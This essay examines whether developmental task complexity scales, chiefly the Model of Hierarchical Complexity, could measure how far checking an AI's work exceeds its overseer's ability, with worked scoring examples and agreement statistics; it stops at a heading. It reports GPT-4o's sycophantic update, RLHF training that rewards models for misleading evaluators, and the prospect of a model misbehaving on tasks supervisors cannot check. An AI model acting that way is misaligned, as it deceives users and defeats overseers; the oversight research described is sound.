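# Can task complexity scales measure the gap between AI outputs and human overseers?

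## Why anyone would measure the distance between an AI's work and its overseer

A task complexity scale ranks tasks by how many layers of organisation they require, so long division ranks above simple addition, and comparing two legal systems ranks above both. Developmental psychologists built such scales to describe how reasoning grows from infancy to adulthood. The most formal is the Model of Hierarchical Complexity (MHC), which the psychologist Michael Commons and several colleagues developed from the early 1980s onwards. It ranks tasks rather than minds, so in principle an analyst could score the task of judging an AI system's output, score the person who has to judge it, and calculate the difference. It is unclear whether that difference would mean anything, but the question matters because so much of AI development depends on somebody's approval.

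### Where human judgement comes in

Some of that approval happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's ratings of a model's answers, trains a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and then adjusts the original model until the reward model scores it well. Each rater is an overseer, the person who must decide whether an AI's work is acceptable. People also judge the model before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a routine in which experienced staff talk to a candidate model at length, and then a small group of users tries it while the company tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

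After release, oversight falls to whoever uses the system. AI agents carry out many steps on their own but pause for their users' permission. Programmers review code that models write. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

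*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a useful overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. Someone who has the responsibility without the power to prevent harm provides only an illusion of human control. A complexity scale could help assess only the overseer's understanding.

### What happens when the judge cannot tell

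People can approve of poor work even when it is simple. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because trial users liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Recognising flattery doesn't take advanced reasoning, so the problem was a failure to look for the right thing rather than the complexity of the work.

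Errors that people cannot find are a different problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students of computer science or electronic engineering ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct. The students could run each program on their own test cases. Their verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time for a model before RLHF and 45.7% afterwards, although the training had barely improved the programs. In a parallel experiment, other people had three minutes to judge answers about a long story, and their error rate also rose after RLHF.

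Later work casts doubt on the rise. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the reward model in the story experiment was never given the story. The model in training was given a version so short that it lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. When they fixed these faults in one setting and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. The programming experiment had milder faults of the same kind. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people.

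So we can infer little about ordinary training from the increase. The starting figure is more reliable because it depends much less on the reward model. Competent students with ten minutes and a working computer got nearly a third of their verdicts wrong. The figure doesn't show why, so we can't tell whether more time would have helped.

For agents, the overseer's limited time and attention seem to be the more pressing problem. Users who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation also weakens the skills needed to check its work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I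 myself barely look at raw code anymore". If Bodkin and colleagues are right, a measure of how far the work exceeds what its overseer can understand would miss the earliest failures.

### What a measure would be for

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard or impossible for people to judge unaided. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of training a system well with a limited amount of human supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Proposed methods include debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge; recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems; and process reward models,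 which score each step of a solution instead of only its result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using such methods in production.

All of this work assumes that someone can tell which tasks need the extra help. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, acknowledged this problem in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Leike said that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks models can do, while the difficulty people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike sorted tasks into levels, starting with level-one tasks, which people can judge alone. For level two they need an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks, for level three an assistant trained on level two, and so on. The scheme depends on knowing a task's level,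 and Leike did not know how anyone would determine it. A model might even learn to recognise the levels better than its supervisors do, and misbehave on the tasks they cannot check.

A working measure of the distance would help a company assign reviews. It could leave the work that a given reviewer can judge to that reviewer, and reserve its specialists, or its AI-assisted review, for the rest. The measure could also serve as a warning. Labs already publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger limits. A complexity scale at least suggests drawing a line where checking the work starts to require more than the overseer has shown they can do.

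Other methods can provide the same information. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research, much as examiners do in a thesis defence, and stop its development if nobody can explain it. An audit tests understanding directly and needs no theory of complexity, but it happens after the work exists and covers one contribution at a time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead gives AI overseers and the models they watch Elo ratings, as used in chess, based on their wins and losses against each other. A complexity scale would be worth the effort if it gave an answer earlier than an audit, or for work that nobody can yet score in wins and losses.

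### From Piaget's stages to orders of complexity

The scales derive from the work of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described children's reasoning as developing through four broad stages: sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete operational and formal operational. Piaget explained the sequence by the growth of mental structures. In 1984, Commons and Francis Richards published a general stage model that based the explanation on the tasks instead, and in 1998 they and three colleagues presented the Model of Hierarchical Complexity (MHC) in its own right. Commons argued in *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity* (2007) that earlier theories had scored a person's response and ignored what the task demanded. The MHC treats the two separately. A task's order is its position on the scale, and a performer's stage is the highest order of task that the performer completes.

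In the 2007 numbering, simple arithmetic is primary (order 7) and long division is concrete (8). Statements about all or some members of a class are abstract (9), and solving for one unknown is formal (10). Systematic tasks (11) involve handling several variables at once, metasystematic tasks (12) involve comparing whole systems, and paradigmatic tasks (13) involve combining such comparisons into a new framework. Some later lists insert an extra order near the bottom, which moves formal up to 11, so numbers from different publications do not always match. According to Commons, few people perform above the formal order. If so, an AI system that performed at the systematic order, one step higher, would be above most of its overseers.

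Kurt Fischer's skill theory, published in 1980, is closely related to Commons's model. Fischer also held that complex skills are built from simpler ones, but he put more emphasis on how a person's level varies with the domain and the support available. The two schools borrowed from each other, and Commons added one of the lower orders at Fischer's suggestion. Commons also treats it as normal for one person to perform at different stages in different areas. This matters for oversight because a lawyer's stage in legal argument is a poor guide to how well that lawyer will handle a database design. Under the formal definition of stage, a single success at an order is enough to place someone there. An overseer who once solved a metasystematic problem is therefore at stage 12, though an employer would also want to know how often the overseer can solve such problems.

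The orders measure a task's layers of organisation, which are easy to confuse with its length. Suppose three friends in a café each have a sandwich for 4 euros and a coffee for 1 euro. The total is 3 × (4 + 1) = 15. Someone who multiplies before adding gets 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, which includes only one of the three coffees. Organising addition and multiplication in a non-arbitrary sequence is an example of coordination, which produces an action one order higher than either operation alone. Adding up forty prices takes longer than adding two and offers more chances to slip, but it only repeats the same action. The longer bill therefore has more horizontal complexity, which is the amount of information or number of steps in a task, but no more hierarchical complexity, which consists of the task's layers of organisation.

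The sum is from Commons, who concedes that plain addition gives the same answer. A waiter could confirm the 15 euros by adding up the six prices, without performing the higher-order action, so checking a result may demand less than producing it did.

The distinction separates two kinds of overloaded reviewer. One has twenty thousand lines of routine code to read and too little time, a problem that more hours or more colleagues would solve. The other has a two-page argument that relates two theories, and cannot follow how they relate. On the MHC's account, more hours of reading will not help this second reviewer, who lacks a way of organising the material. The volume that worries Bodkin and colleagues is mostly horizontal. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues could have had either problem, since the two look alike under a ten-minute limit.

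### Putting people and tasks on one scale

An order comes from analysing a task on paper. To learn how hard the task is in practice, someone has to give it to people and count their mistakes. Psychologists often use the Rasch model for this, a statistical model named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It takes the right and wrong answers of many people to many items and places the people's ability and the items' difficulty on one scale. The probability P that a person gets an item right is

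P = 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. P depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. If difficulty exceeds ability by one logit, P falls to 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%, and at two logits it is 12%.

The complexity gap is the order of the checking task minus the overseer's stage, where the checking task is deciding whether an output is acceptable, as distinct from producing it. Like the difference between difficulty and ability in the Rasch model, the gap compares a task with a person, but the definition of an order doesn't fix how many logits one order equals. If an overseer's ability matches the difficulty of tasks at their own stage, a gap of one order might equal half a logit, which leaves a 38% chance of success, or four logits, which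 leaves 2%. A model of checking would also need a floor, because the Rasch formula falls towards zero as items get harder, while someone who tosses a coin gets about half of all accept-or-reject verdicts right.

### Four things that must hold

The proposal works only if all of the following are true.

1. Analysts can score the tasks. Given an AI's output, they can say what order of task it is to check it, and different analysts reach the same answer.
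2. They can score the people too, on the same scale and in the field where those people do their checking.
3. The scale predicts difficulty. Tasks of a higher order are harder in practice, and not merely longer or less familiar. Commons cites a correlation of .92 between the order of a task and performance on it.
4. The difference predicts failed checking: as the complexity gap grows, overseers accept more bad work or reject more good work.

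Searches of arXiv and the web found no published study of AI oversight that scored a checking task, scored the overseer, and then counted the overseer's mistakes. The searches did not cover PubMed, the medical database, so they could have missed a study in the psychological literature. The closest work uses developmental stages to describe AI models. Endo (2025), in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, names the MHC as a promising way to measure an AI's development but uses Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning instead. Endo reports that a version of GPT-4o with extra training gave answers at the highest stage, though the study included no overseers.

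Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, come closer in one respect, because they gave the same test to people and to language models. Each completed twenty unfinished sentences, and the researchers rated the results on Robert Kegan's stages, which describe how people make sense of their experience. Text from larger and newer models tended to rate higher. The human answers were harder to rate, with three raters agreeing unanimously on only 23 of 83 people, and the researchers warn that their labels describe the responses and not the respondents. They also didn't ask anyone to check anyone else's work, and a model whose sentences rate above a programmer's could still write code that the programmer can easily check.

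## How to find the order of a task

To find a task's order, an analyst lists the actions it requires, finds which of them organise others, and counts the layers. *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders* (Commons, Li and colleagues, 2014) gives the rules for this. It defines an action as any behaviour that produces an outcome, and a task as the set of actions needed to reach an objective.

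### Counting the layers

An action is one order higher than the actions it combines if it meets three conditions:

1. Its definition refers to two or more actions of the next lower order.
2. It organises those actions, meaning that it specifies how they combine.
3. The organisation is not arbitrary. Some other arrangement of the same actions would fail to do the job.

Multiplication does not rank above addition by this test. It is defined using addition, since 3 × 4 means 4 + 4 + 4, but it makes no difference which 4 comes first. Commons and colleagues therefore place both at the primary order (7).

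Working out a × (b + c), the form of the café bill, does rank higher. With 2 × (3 + 5), adding first gives 16, while multiplying 2 by 3 and then adding 5 gives 11, which is wrong. Multiplying each term separately and then adding the products, 6 + 10, is also correct, but those steps must follow a set sequence too. The task is concrete (8) because it requires putting two primary actions, addition and multiplication, in a sequence that works.

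*Development of Behavioral Stages in Animals* describes counting coordinations down to a set of elementary actions. Since every action organises at least two from the order below, a formal task (order 10) traced down to order 1 would contain at least 2^9, or 512, simple actions. The worked examples avoid this long count by starting from a familiar action that already has a place on the scale, such as addition, and counting upwards.

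Two formulas summarise the counting. Write h(a) for the order of action a, and a ∘ b for doing a and then b.

- Chain rule: h(a ∘ b) = max(h(a), h(b)), if the sequence makes no difference to the outcome.
- Coordination rule: h(a ∘ b) = max(h(a), h(b)) + 1, if h(a) = h(b) and the sequence does make a difference.

The remaining axioms are less important. A more complex action gets a higher number, and if a is more complex than b, and b is more complex than c, then a is more complex than c. An optional axiom sets the distance between neighbouring orders at 1. This spacing is true of the numbers (8 minus 7 is 1), but it can't show that each step up is equally hard for people.

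The table below gives the orders from primary upwards. Dare Association's *The Model of Hierarchical Complexity* uses the newer numbering, from 0 to 16, so its numbers for these orders are one higher than the table's. The historical examples come from Commons and Richards's *Four Postformal Stages*, where "postformal" means everything above the formal order.

| Order | Name | What the task requires | Example |
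|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Primary | Single arithmetic operations, simple rules about what follows what | 3 + 5 |
| 8 | Concrete | Coordinating primary actions | 2 × (3 + 5), long division, planning a deal |
| 9 | Abstract | Forming variables out of particular cases | "We all die" |
| 10 | Formal | Relating variables, with one cause or one unknown | Solving an equation for one unknown |
| 11 | Systematic | Relating several such relations | Solving two equations together |
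| 12 | Metasystematic | Comparing or combining whole systems | Showing that two systems share a structure |
| 13 | Paradigmatic | Fitting metasystems into a new paradigm | Maxwell's union of electricity and magnetism |
| 14 | Cross-paradigmatic | Combining paradigms into a new field | Newton's mathematical physics |
| 15 | Meta-cross-paradigmatic | Reflecting on the limits of cross-paradigmatic thinking | None in these sources |

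Computing one instance of the distributive law is a concrete task, but *Why Postformal Stages of Development are not Formal, but Postformal* (Commons, Ross and Miller) places the general statement, x × (y + z) = (x × y) + (x × z) for all numbers, at the formal order. The paper also illustrates the step from formal to systematic with the equations x = ½y − 2z and 2x = y + 2z. Formal actions can only rearrange each equation, giving y = 2x + 4z and y = 2x − 2z. Subtracting one from the other leaves 6z = 0, so z is zero and y is 2x. This step is systematic because it organises two formal relations, and the rules for rearranging a single equation don't prescribe it.

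### The laundry problem in five versions

The laundry problem derives from a task in which Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder asked people to find out what controls the swing of a pendulum, which requires changing one factor while holding the others constant. Later researchers replaced the pendulum with healthy or sick plants, and then with stained cloths. Originally, everyone got the same problem, and a scorer inferred each person's stage from an interview. Commons and colleagues instead wrote a separate version for each order, so the order was a property of the question and each answer was either right or wrong.

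In every version, people see which ingredients went into some washes and whether the stain came out. They then predict the result of another wash.

- The primary version shows two washes with one ingredient each. The prediction repeats one of them, so the answer is there to read off.
- The concrete version shows four washes and involves several ingredients. The answer is still there to read off, but people have to consider two or more pairs of ingredient and outcome to find it.
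- The abstract version shows three washes with two ingredients, only one of which matters. People have to look at one ingredient at a time and see which goes consistently with a clean cloth.
- The formal version shows six washes with four ingredients each. One ingredient still decides the result, but people have to apply the single-ingredient test methodically to all four.
- The systematic version also has four ingredients, and two of them decide the result together, under a rule such as "A and B" or "A or B".

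Suppose that a cloth comes out clean only with powdered bleach and hot water. Someone who tests the bleach alone finds that powder sometimes works and sometimes fails, and testing hot water alone gives equally mixed results, so no rule about a single ingredient fits. To find the right rule, they have to test pairs of ingredients and decide how they combine, which organises the one-at-a-time tests used in the formal version of the task.

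The versions demonstrate the method well because a higher-order version is not always longer. The abstract version shows fewer washes than the concrete one, and the formal and systematic versions use the same number of ingredients. The 113 adults who took the test online found the versions harder in the predicted sequence.

### An illustration: a change to a database

The method would apply to an overseer such as an engineer who has to decide whether to accept an AI agent's change to an online shop's database.

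At the formal order, the engineer's question is about a single cause. Suppose the page listing a customer's past purchases is slow. The agent says that the database is searching through every purchase the shop has recorded, and adds an index so that the database can go straight to one customer's purchases. The engineer can check whether the missing index caused the delay by loading the page with and without the index, on the same data and machine.

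At the systematic order, causes interact. To speed up payment, the agent removes a lock that made each purchase wait until the previous one had updated the stock count. The shop now occasionally sells things it doesn't have, but only when the lock is missing and two customers buy the last copy at the same moment. An engineer won't find the fault by testing the new code with one customer at a time, or by testing the old code with simultaneous purchases.

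In this version, the engineer's conclusion combines two formal relations. The first is that purchases can overlap without the lock, and the second is that overlapping purchases can both read the same stock count. Each relation links abstract variables, such as whether the lock is present. These variables summarize concrete facts about what happened in particular pairs of purchases. Reading one entry in the log (one in stock, one sold, none left) is a primary task.

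The metasystematic question requires comparing two designs. The agent proposes to replace the single central stock count with a copy in each region, and to synchronise the copies every few minutes. The central design never sells the same item twice, but it stops taking orders when the connection fails. The regional design keeps selling through a failure, but sometimes has to cancel an order afterwards. Each design is a system of interacting causes, and the engineer has to decide which system's guarantees the shop needs more.

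The size of the change doesn't indicate its order. Removing the lock might take one line of code, while the index might cover fifty million purchases. The engineer's question matters much more, and reviewers often get no question beyond "is this all right?" Commons and Richards hold that finding a question requires one order more than answering one that someone else has asked. They say that finding a problem that addresses the question adds another order, and identifying the underlying phenomenon adds a third.

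These increments give absurd results when applied to everyday work. An engineer who noticed the slow page, wondered why, and traced it to a missing index would be working at order 13, the same order as Maxwell. Commons and Richards were writing about innovators, and they don't derive the increments from the conditions for coordination. But even one extra order would change the score of most reviews. For example, the index question would move from formal to systematic if the engineer had to think of it instead of receiving it.

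### A slip in the printed rule

The coordination rule above corrects an error in the 2014 paper, which gives the condition as h(a ∘ b) ≠ h(b ∘ a). This means that doing a then b has a different order of complexity from doing b then a. The condition can never hold. Suppose it held for two actions of order 7. The rule would then put a ∘ b at order 8. But the condition is the same with a and b swapped, so the rule would also put b ∘ a at order 8, and the two orders would be equal, which contradicts the condition. Taken literally, the printed rules never let two actions of order 7 produce anything higher than 7, and the same problem occurs at every other order.

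Definition 4 of the same paper compares outcomes instead. If every sequence of the actions gives the same outcome, the actions form a chain. If at least one sequence, but not every one, gives the required outcome, they form a coordination. This fits the arithmetic example, where one sequence gave 16 and another gave 11, and is presumably the intended meaning throughout the paper.

A smaller gap remains after the correction. The coordination rule covers only actions of equal order, and the chain rule only actions that can be done in any sequence. Neither rule gives the order of a task in which, say, a systematic analysis has to come before a simple sum. According to the paper's commentary, combining actions of different orders does not produce one that is an order higher, which suggests that the whole task keeps the order of its most complex part.

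### Socks before shoes

Comparing outcomes makes the rule consistent but very easy to satisfy. For example, putting on a sock and putting on a shoe are presumably actions of the same order, and reversing them gives a different outcome. Definition 4 therefore makes putting on both a coordination, one order above putting on a sock. Few people would call that a new layer of reasoning, but Core Complexity's *A brief Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity* uses a similar example, in which a player in a game has to deliver a trumpet before getting a keyboard back. The introduction treats this fixed sequence as the key to the example.

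Commons, Ross and Miller tell scorers to ask whether the definition of the last action in a sequence refers to the actions before it. They say this question is usually enough to show when the sequence is only a chain. The definition of putting on a shoe doesn't mention socks, so putting on socks and then shoes is a chain, as common sense suggests.

Applied strictly, though, the question also rules out a × (b + c) when someone adds first, because the last step is then an ordinary multiplication. The calculation passes only if the analyst asks about all of it instead of the last step, but then "putting on one's footwear" passes too. The analyst seems to separate the two cases by judging that knowing how to handle brackets is reasoning and knowing that socks go on before shoes is not. I suspect most analysts would agree about these two cases.

 

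Many software tasks are harder to classify. A release checklist, for example, may have twenty steps that must run in a fixed sequence. It counts as a coordination if the analyst thinks the person following it needs to understand why the sequence matters, and otherwise as one long chain.

### Simpler routes to the same answer

A person may also reach the right answer by a simpler method than the analyst had in mind. Commons conceded that plain addition gives the answer to 3 × (4 + 1), but replied that people who can use both methods show "a greater freedom of mental functioning". Even if that is true, his reply leaves open what order the task has for someone who only adds.

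*Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)* (Commons, Miller and colleagues, 2005), the model's scoring manual, sets a stricter rule. A person earns the higher stage only by completing the task through the integrated approach, with the lower actions properly coordinated. This stops the adder from getting undeserved credit, but the scorer has to know how each person reached the answer. The laundry study recorded only whether answers were right, which its authors considered an improvement on the old interviews, but it is hard to score from answers alone and also prevent undeserved credit.

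Simpler solutions are hard to rule out, even in purpose-built puzzles. In the plant problem, whenever one factor explained which plants were healthy, the combination of the other factors explained it too, although almost nobody noticed. According to the description of the formal laundry version, many of the combinations in the predictions matched ones people had already seen. If so, people could find the matching wash and copy its result, which is only a concrete task. The description may be missing a "not", though, since the version makes little sense otherwise.

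The engineer at the online shop has far more freedom to choose a method than someone taking a test. The engineer could run a script that makes thousands of simultaneous purchases and reports whether the stock count ever falls below zero. Reading the report takes only primary arithmetic, though someone had to realise that simultaneous purchases needed testing. The order that matters for oversight is that of the simplest route that reliably gives the right verdict, because the overseer is free to take it. Task analysis can only give an upper bound on that order. It can show that a systematic route exists, but it can't rule out that someone will find a formal one.

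### More than one way to divide a task

Even when everyone uses the same route, analysts can divide it differently. For example, an installation might have eight steps, each of the primary order (order 7), that must run in a fixed sequence. If the analyst treats them as a single list, the installation coordinates eight order 7 actions and is therefore order 8. If the analyst groups the steps into four pairs, joins the pairs into two halves, and then joins the halves, every grouping satisfies the coordination rule and the installation is order 10. The axioms do not determine which grouping is correct.

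Commons, Ross and Miller mention that other coordinations would also solve their pair of equations, and that all of them are meant to eliminate a variable. These alternatives give the same order because they all organise two formal relations. The order they give another example is less certain. They observe that a second distributive law fails for numbers but holds for sets, and they place this observation at the systematic order. (Their printed formulas contain errors. The correct law for sets is x ∪ (y ∩ z) = (x ∪ y) ∩ (x ∪ z), whereas 1 + (2 × 3) is 7 and (1 + 2) × (1 + 3) is 12.) But the observation seems to compare two systems, arithmetic and the algebra of sets, which would make the task metasystematic.

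The model's history also shows how easily an analyst can miss a layer. Commons and Richards recall that in 1978 they had most of the stages but lacked the systematic and paradigmatic ones. Herb Koplowitz pointed out that a metasystem must be about some system, and Elena Jomar pointed out that a cross-paradigmatic stage needs a paradigmatic stage to cross. By 2014 Commons and colleagues had checked over 50 task sequences and were very confident that no further orders existed below 15. The list has since gained an order near the bottom, but this doesn't change the distance between an adult's stage and an adult's task.

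Other theorists of task complexity have had similar disputes. In *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough*, Pascual-Leone (1998) challenged a rival method's analyses of balance scales and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The rival method counts the relations a person must consider together. These tasks are among the simplest and most studied in the field, and analysts could disagree in many more ways about a change to a working database.

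The order can depend on who performs the task. In the 2014 paper, four trained scorers agreed that telling letters apart is order 3 for a pigeon and order 6 for a person, since letters are meaningless shapes to the pigeon. This is hard to reconcile with a scale that is supposed to rank tasks and not minds. The scorers also put seeing a difference in brightness at order 1, choosing between bright and dark at order 2, and saying which is which at order 4. This suggests that an engineer who only has to click "approve" may face a task of a different order from one who has to explain what is wrong.

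### The highest orders

Some critics doubt that there is anything above the formal order to measure. Eeva Kallio and Helena Marchand, among others, suggested that postformal stages might be extensions of formal reasoning or lacked an adequate specification. Commons, Ross and Miller replied mainly with an argument from set theory. A systematic action is a set whose elements are formal actions, and a set can't equal one of its own elements, so the systematic action can't be a formal one.

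Having two elements doesn't show that a task is above the formal order, because two formal actions in a chain also make a set with two elements, and the chain rule leaves that chain at the formal order. The pair of equations is better evidence because it shows something specific that the formal rules leave undecided. But a textbook can supply the missing instruction, and a student who follows it line by line may only ever rearrange single equations. Commons and Richards partly allow for this by saying that a task's difficulty depends on how much support a person gets as well as on the task's order.

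The descriptions of the orders become vaguer higher up the scale. Young found the accounts of the highest orders not precise enough in a 2011 book on theories descended from Piaget's, and Ross, Commons and three co-authors found the same in a 2014 paper. Commons and Richards themselves say that researchers have barely examined the cross-paradigmatic order because so few people can solve tasks that complex, and that for now researchers can only analyse historical examples.

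One of those examples credits Copernicus with coordinating the geometry of ellipses with a sun-centred view of the planets, but Copernicus used circles, and Kepler introduced ellipses decades later. Commons and Richards also classify psychophysics as a new paradigm but Darwin's theory of evolution as a new field. They explain that a field contains more than one paradigm, but they don't count the layers in either case. An analyst who placed an AI system's work at order 13 or 14 would be relying mostly on its resemblance to famous discoveries.

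## How to score a written answer, and how well scorers agree

The laundry problem places people on the scale by whether they get the right answer. Overseers seldom take such tests at work, but they do write comments on code, explanations of why they rejected a draft, and reports of what they checked. An analyst who could score that text would learn the overseer's stage without a test, and could score an AI system's writing the same way. But someone has to judge how complex the writing is, and two people may judge it differently.

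### What a scorer looks for

The psychologist Theo Dawson, who wrote an early version of the Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS) with Commons and others, explained the method in "Layers of Structure", a 2001 article in The Genetic Epistemologist. Scorers using older systems, such as Kohlberg's for moral reasoning, match a statement to similar statements in a manual. HCSS scorers instead look for two features that can appear in a text on any subject.

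One feature is how abstract the concepts are. As people develop, they combine simpler actions into a single idea, which they can then build on. "Waiting time", for example, stands for many separate occasions when somebody waited. The other feature is the logical structure of the argument. A definitional statement describes what something is, a linear one describes how one thing depends on another, and a multivariate one relates several things at once.

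These three structures recur with each new kind of concept, so a scorer needs to identify both the structure and the kind of concept to find an answer's order. For example, a child who says that the bigger boy runs faster and an economist who says that higher prices reduce demand are both making linear statements. The table below pairs structures with kinds of concept. Dawson regarded its last two orders as hypothetical.

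| Kind of concept | Definitional | Linear | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations of particular things | Preoperational (6) | Primary (7) | Concrete (8) |
| Abstractions | Abstract (9) | Formal (10) | Systematic (11) |
| Principles | Metasystematic (12) | Paradigmatic (13) | Cross-paradigmatic (14) |

Suppose two engineers review the AI agent's proposal to remove the lock from the online shop's payment code. The first writes:

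"I'd approve this. The lock makes customers wait, and the busier the shop is, the longer they wait. Without it, payment will be faster."

The second writes:

"Without the lock, payment is faster at busy times, but two purchases can then read the same stock count. That only causes trouble when stock is low. I'd keep the lock for items that are nearly sold out and remove it for the rest."

Both engineers write about abstractions, such as how busy the shop is and how long people wait, rather than about one customer's visit. The first engineer makes waiting time depend on how busy the shop is. This is a linear structure, so the answer is formal (10). The second engineer gives one relation about speed and another about overselling, then derives a rule that accounts for both. This structure is multivariate, so the answer is systematic (11).

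The second answer is also nearly twice as long, 44 words against 24, partly because stating two relations takes more words than stating one. But the first answer would still be formal if the engineer added three sentences about other pages that the lock slows down. If the second engineer wrote only "Drop the lock where stock is plentiful", a scorer would have to guess at the reasoning. Review comments are often that short, so a low score may mean only that the writer was in a hurry.

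For the 2001 article, Dawson asked eight expert scorers to think aloud as they scored pieces of interviews. Six used the HCSS, and two used Kohlberg's system and a related one for ideas about the good life. The average scores of the two groups fell within one full order of each other 97.6% of the time. That margin is generous, because the two engineers' answers are themselves only one order apart. A group that scored both answers as formal would count as agreeing with a group that scored both as systematic. Averaging within each group also hides disagreement among its members.

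### Fractions of a level

Dawson later developed the Lectical Assessment System (LAS), which scores reasoning in fractions of a level. A level is as wide as an order, so a text at 10.5 is halfway between the formal and systematic orders. Dawson describes the scoring in *The LAS*, a document from the company that sold these assessments. An analyst makes at least five separate scoring decisions per assessment, and about a fifth of assessments go to two or more certified analysts. Since 2007, Dawson reports, their scores have agreed within a quarter of a level at least 85% of the time. Before that, they agreed within a third of a level 85% of the time.

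The company treats 85% agreement as a minimum. If agreement falls below it, the company reviews the scoring, and analysts work together to reconcile scores that differ by more than a quarter of a level. This is sensible quality control, but it makes the figure hard to generalise, because analysts who regularly settle their differences will come to share habits that a newcomer with the same manual might not have.

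In 2004 Dawson and Mark Wilson published a computerised method, the Lexical Abstraction Assessment System (LAAS), which estimates a text's order from its vocabulary. They reported that its estimates were within a third of an order of human scores more than 80% of the time. Its successor is the Computerized Lectical Assessment System (CLAS). Vocabulary is a good guide to how abstract a text's concepts are, but a poorer guide to how its argument fits together. The two engineers use much the same words, so a program that used only vocabulary might have trouble telling their answers apart.

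The LAAS figure comes from human speech and writing. Xiao and colleagues rated sentences that AI models had completed, but used Kegan's stages, which don't convert into orders.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Exact agreement is the share of texts to which two scorers give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it counts a near miss as a complete failure and makes no allowance for luck. For example, *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* (Madl and Cook-Greuter, 2026) used a set of 851 people, 36% of whom were at the same stage. A scorer could have reached 36% accuracy by assigning everyone that stage without reading the answers.

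Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the same data, an AI scorer gave the same score as the human expert for 86.1% of people. Scores assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched for 27.2%, so kappa is about (0.861 − 0.272) / (1 − 0.272), or 0.81.

Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses. In its usual form the penalty is the square of the distance, so a miss by two stages costs four times as much as a miss by one:

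weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the scorers) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The AI scorer's weighted kappa was 0.93, well above 0.81, because most of its errors were only one stage out.

Weighted kappa depends heavily on which texts the scorers receive, even when they disagree equally often and by the same amount. Suppose two scorers agree on half of the texts and differ by one stage on the other half, so their mean squared difference is 0.5. If the texts are spread evenly over four stages, the mean squared difference expected by chance is 2.5 and weighted kappa is 0.80. If the texts are spread evenly over eight stages, the difference expected by chance is 10.5 and weighted kappa is 0.95.

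The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores on a continuous scale. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts:

ICC = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(scorers)/k)

V(texts) is the variance due to the texts, V(scorers) is the variance due to disagreement between scorers, and k is the number of scorers whose scores the researchers average. Averaging scores from more scorers or choosing texts that differ more raises the ICC.

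### How much error the gap inherits

To compute a complexity gap, we need to know the error of a score in levels. None of these three statistics gives that error, but the LAS figure does if we assume that scoring errors are normally distributed and independent between analysts.

In a normal distribution, 85% of values lie within 1.44 standard deviations of the mean. If 85% of the differences between paired scores are smaller than 0.25 of a level, the standard deviation of a difference is 0.25 / 1.44, or 0.174. The range that holds 95% of differences is then

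±1.96 × 0.174 = ±0.34 of a level

A gap is also a difference between two scores, one for the checking task and one for the overseer. If analysts score both as precisely as they score texts, the gap has the same error range of ±0.34. A measured gap of one order would be clearly above zero, but a gap of a quarter of an order could easily be scoring error. Averaging two analysts' scores for both the task and the overseer would reduce the range to ±0.24. With the older figure of a third of a level, the range is ±0.45 when one analyst gives each score.

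The assumption about tasks is optimistic. The eight-step installation described earlier was scored at order 8 or order 10 depending on how the analyst grouped the steps, and that difference alone is six times the range. The calculation also leaves out how the overseer varies between days or subjects. And it can't detect an error that all the analysts make, because a shared error produces no difference between them.

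### The dispute over STAGES

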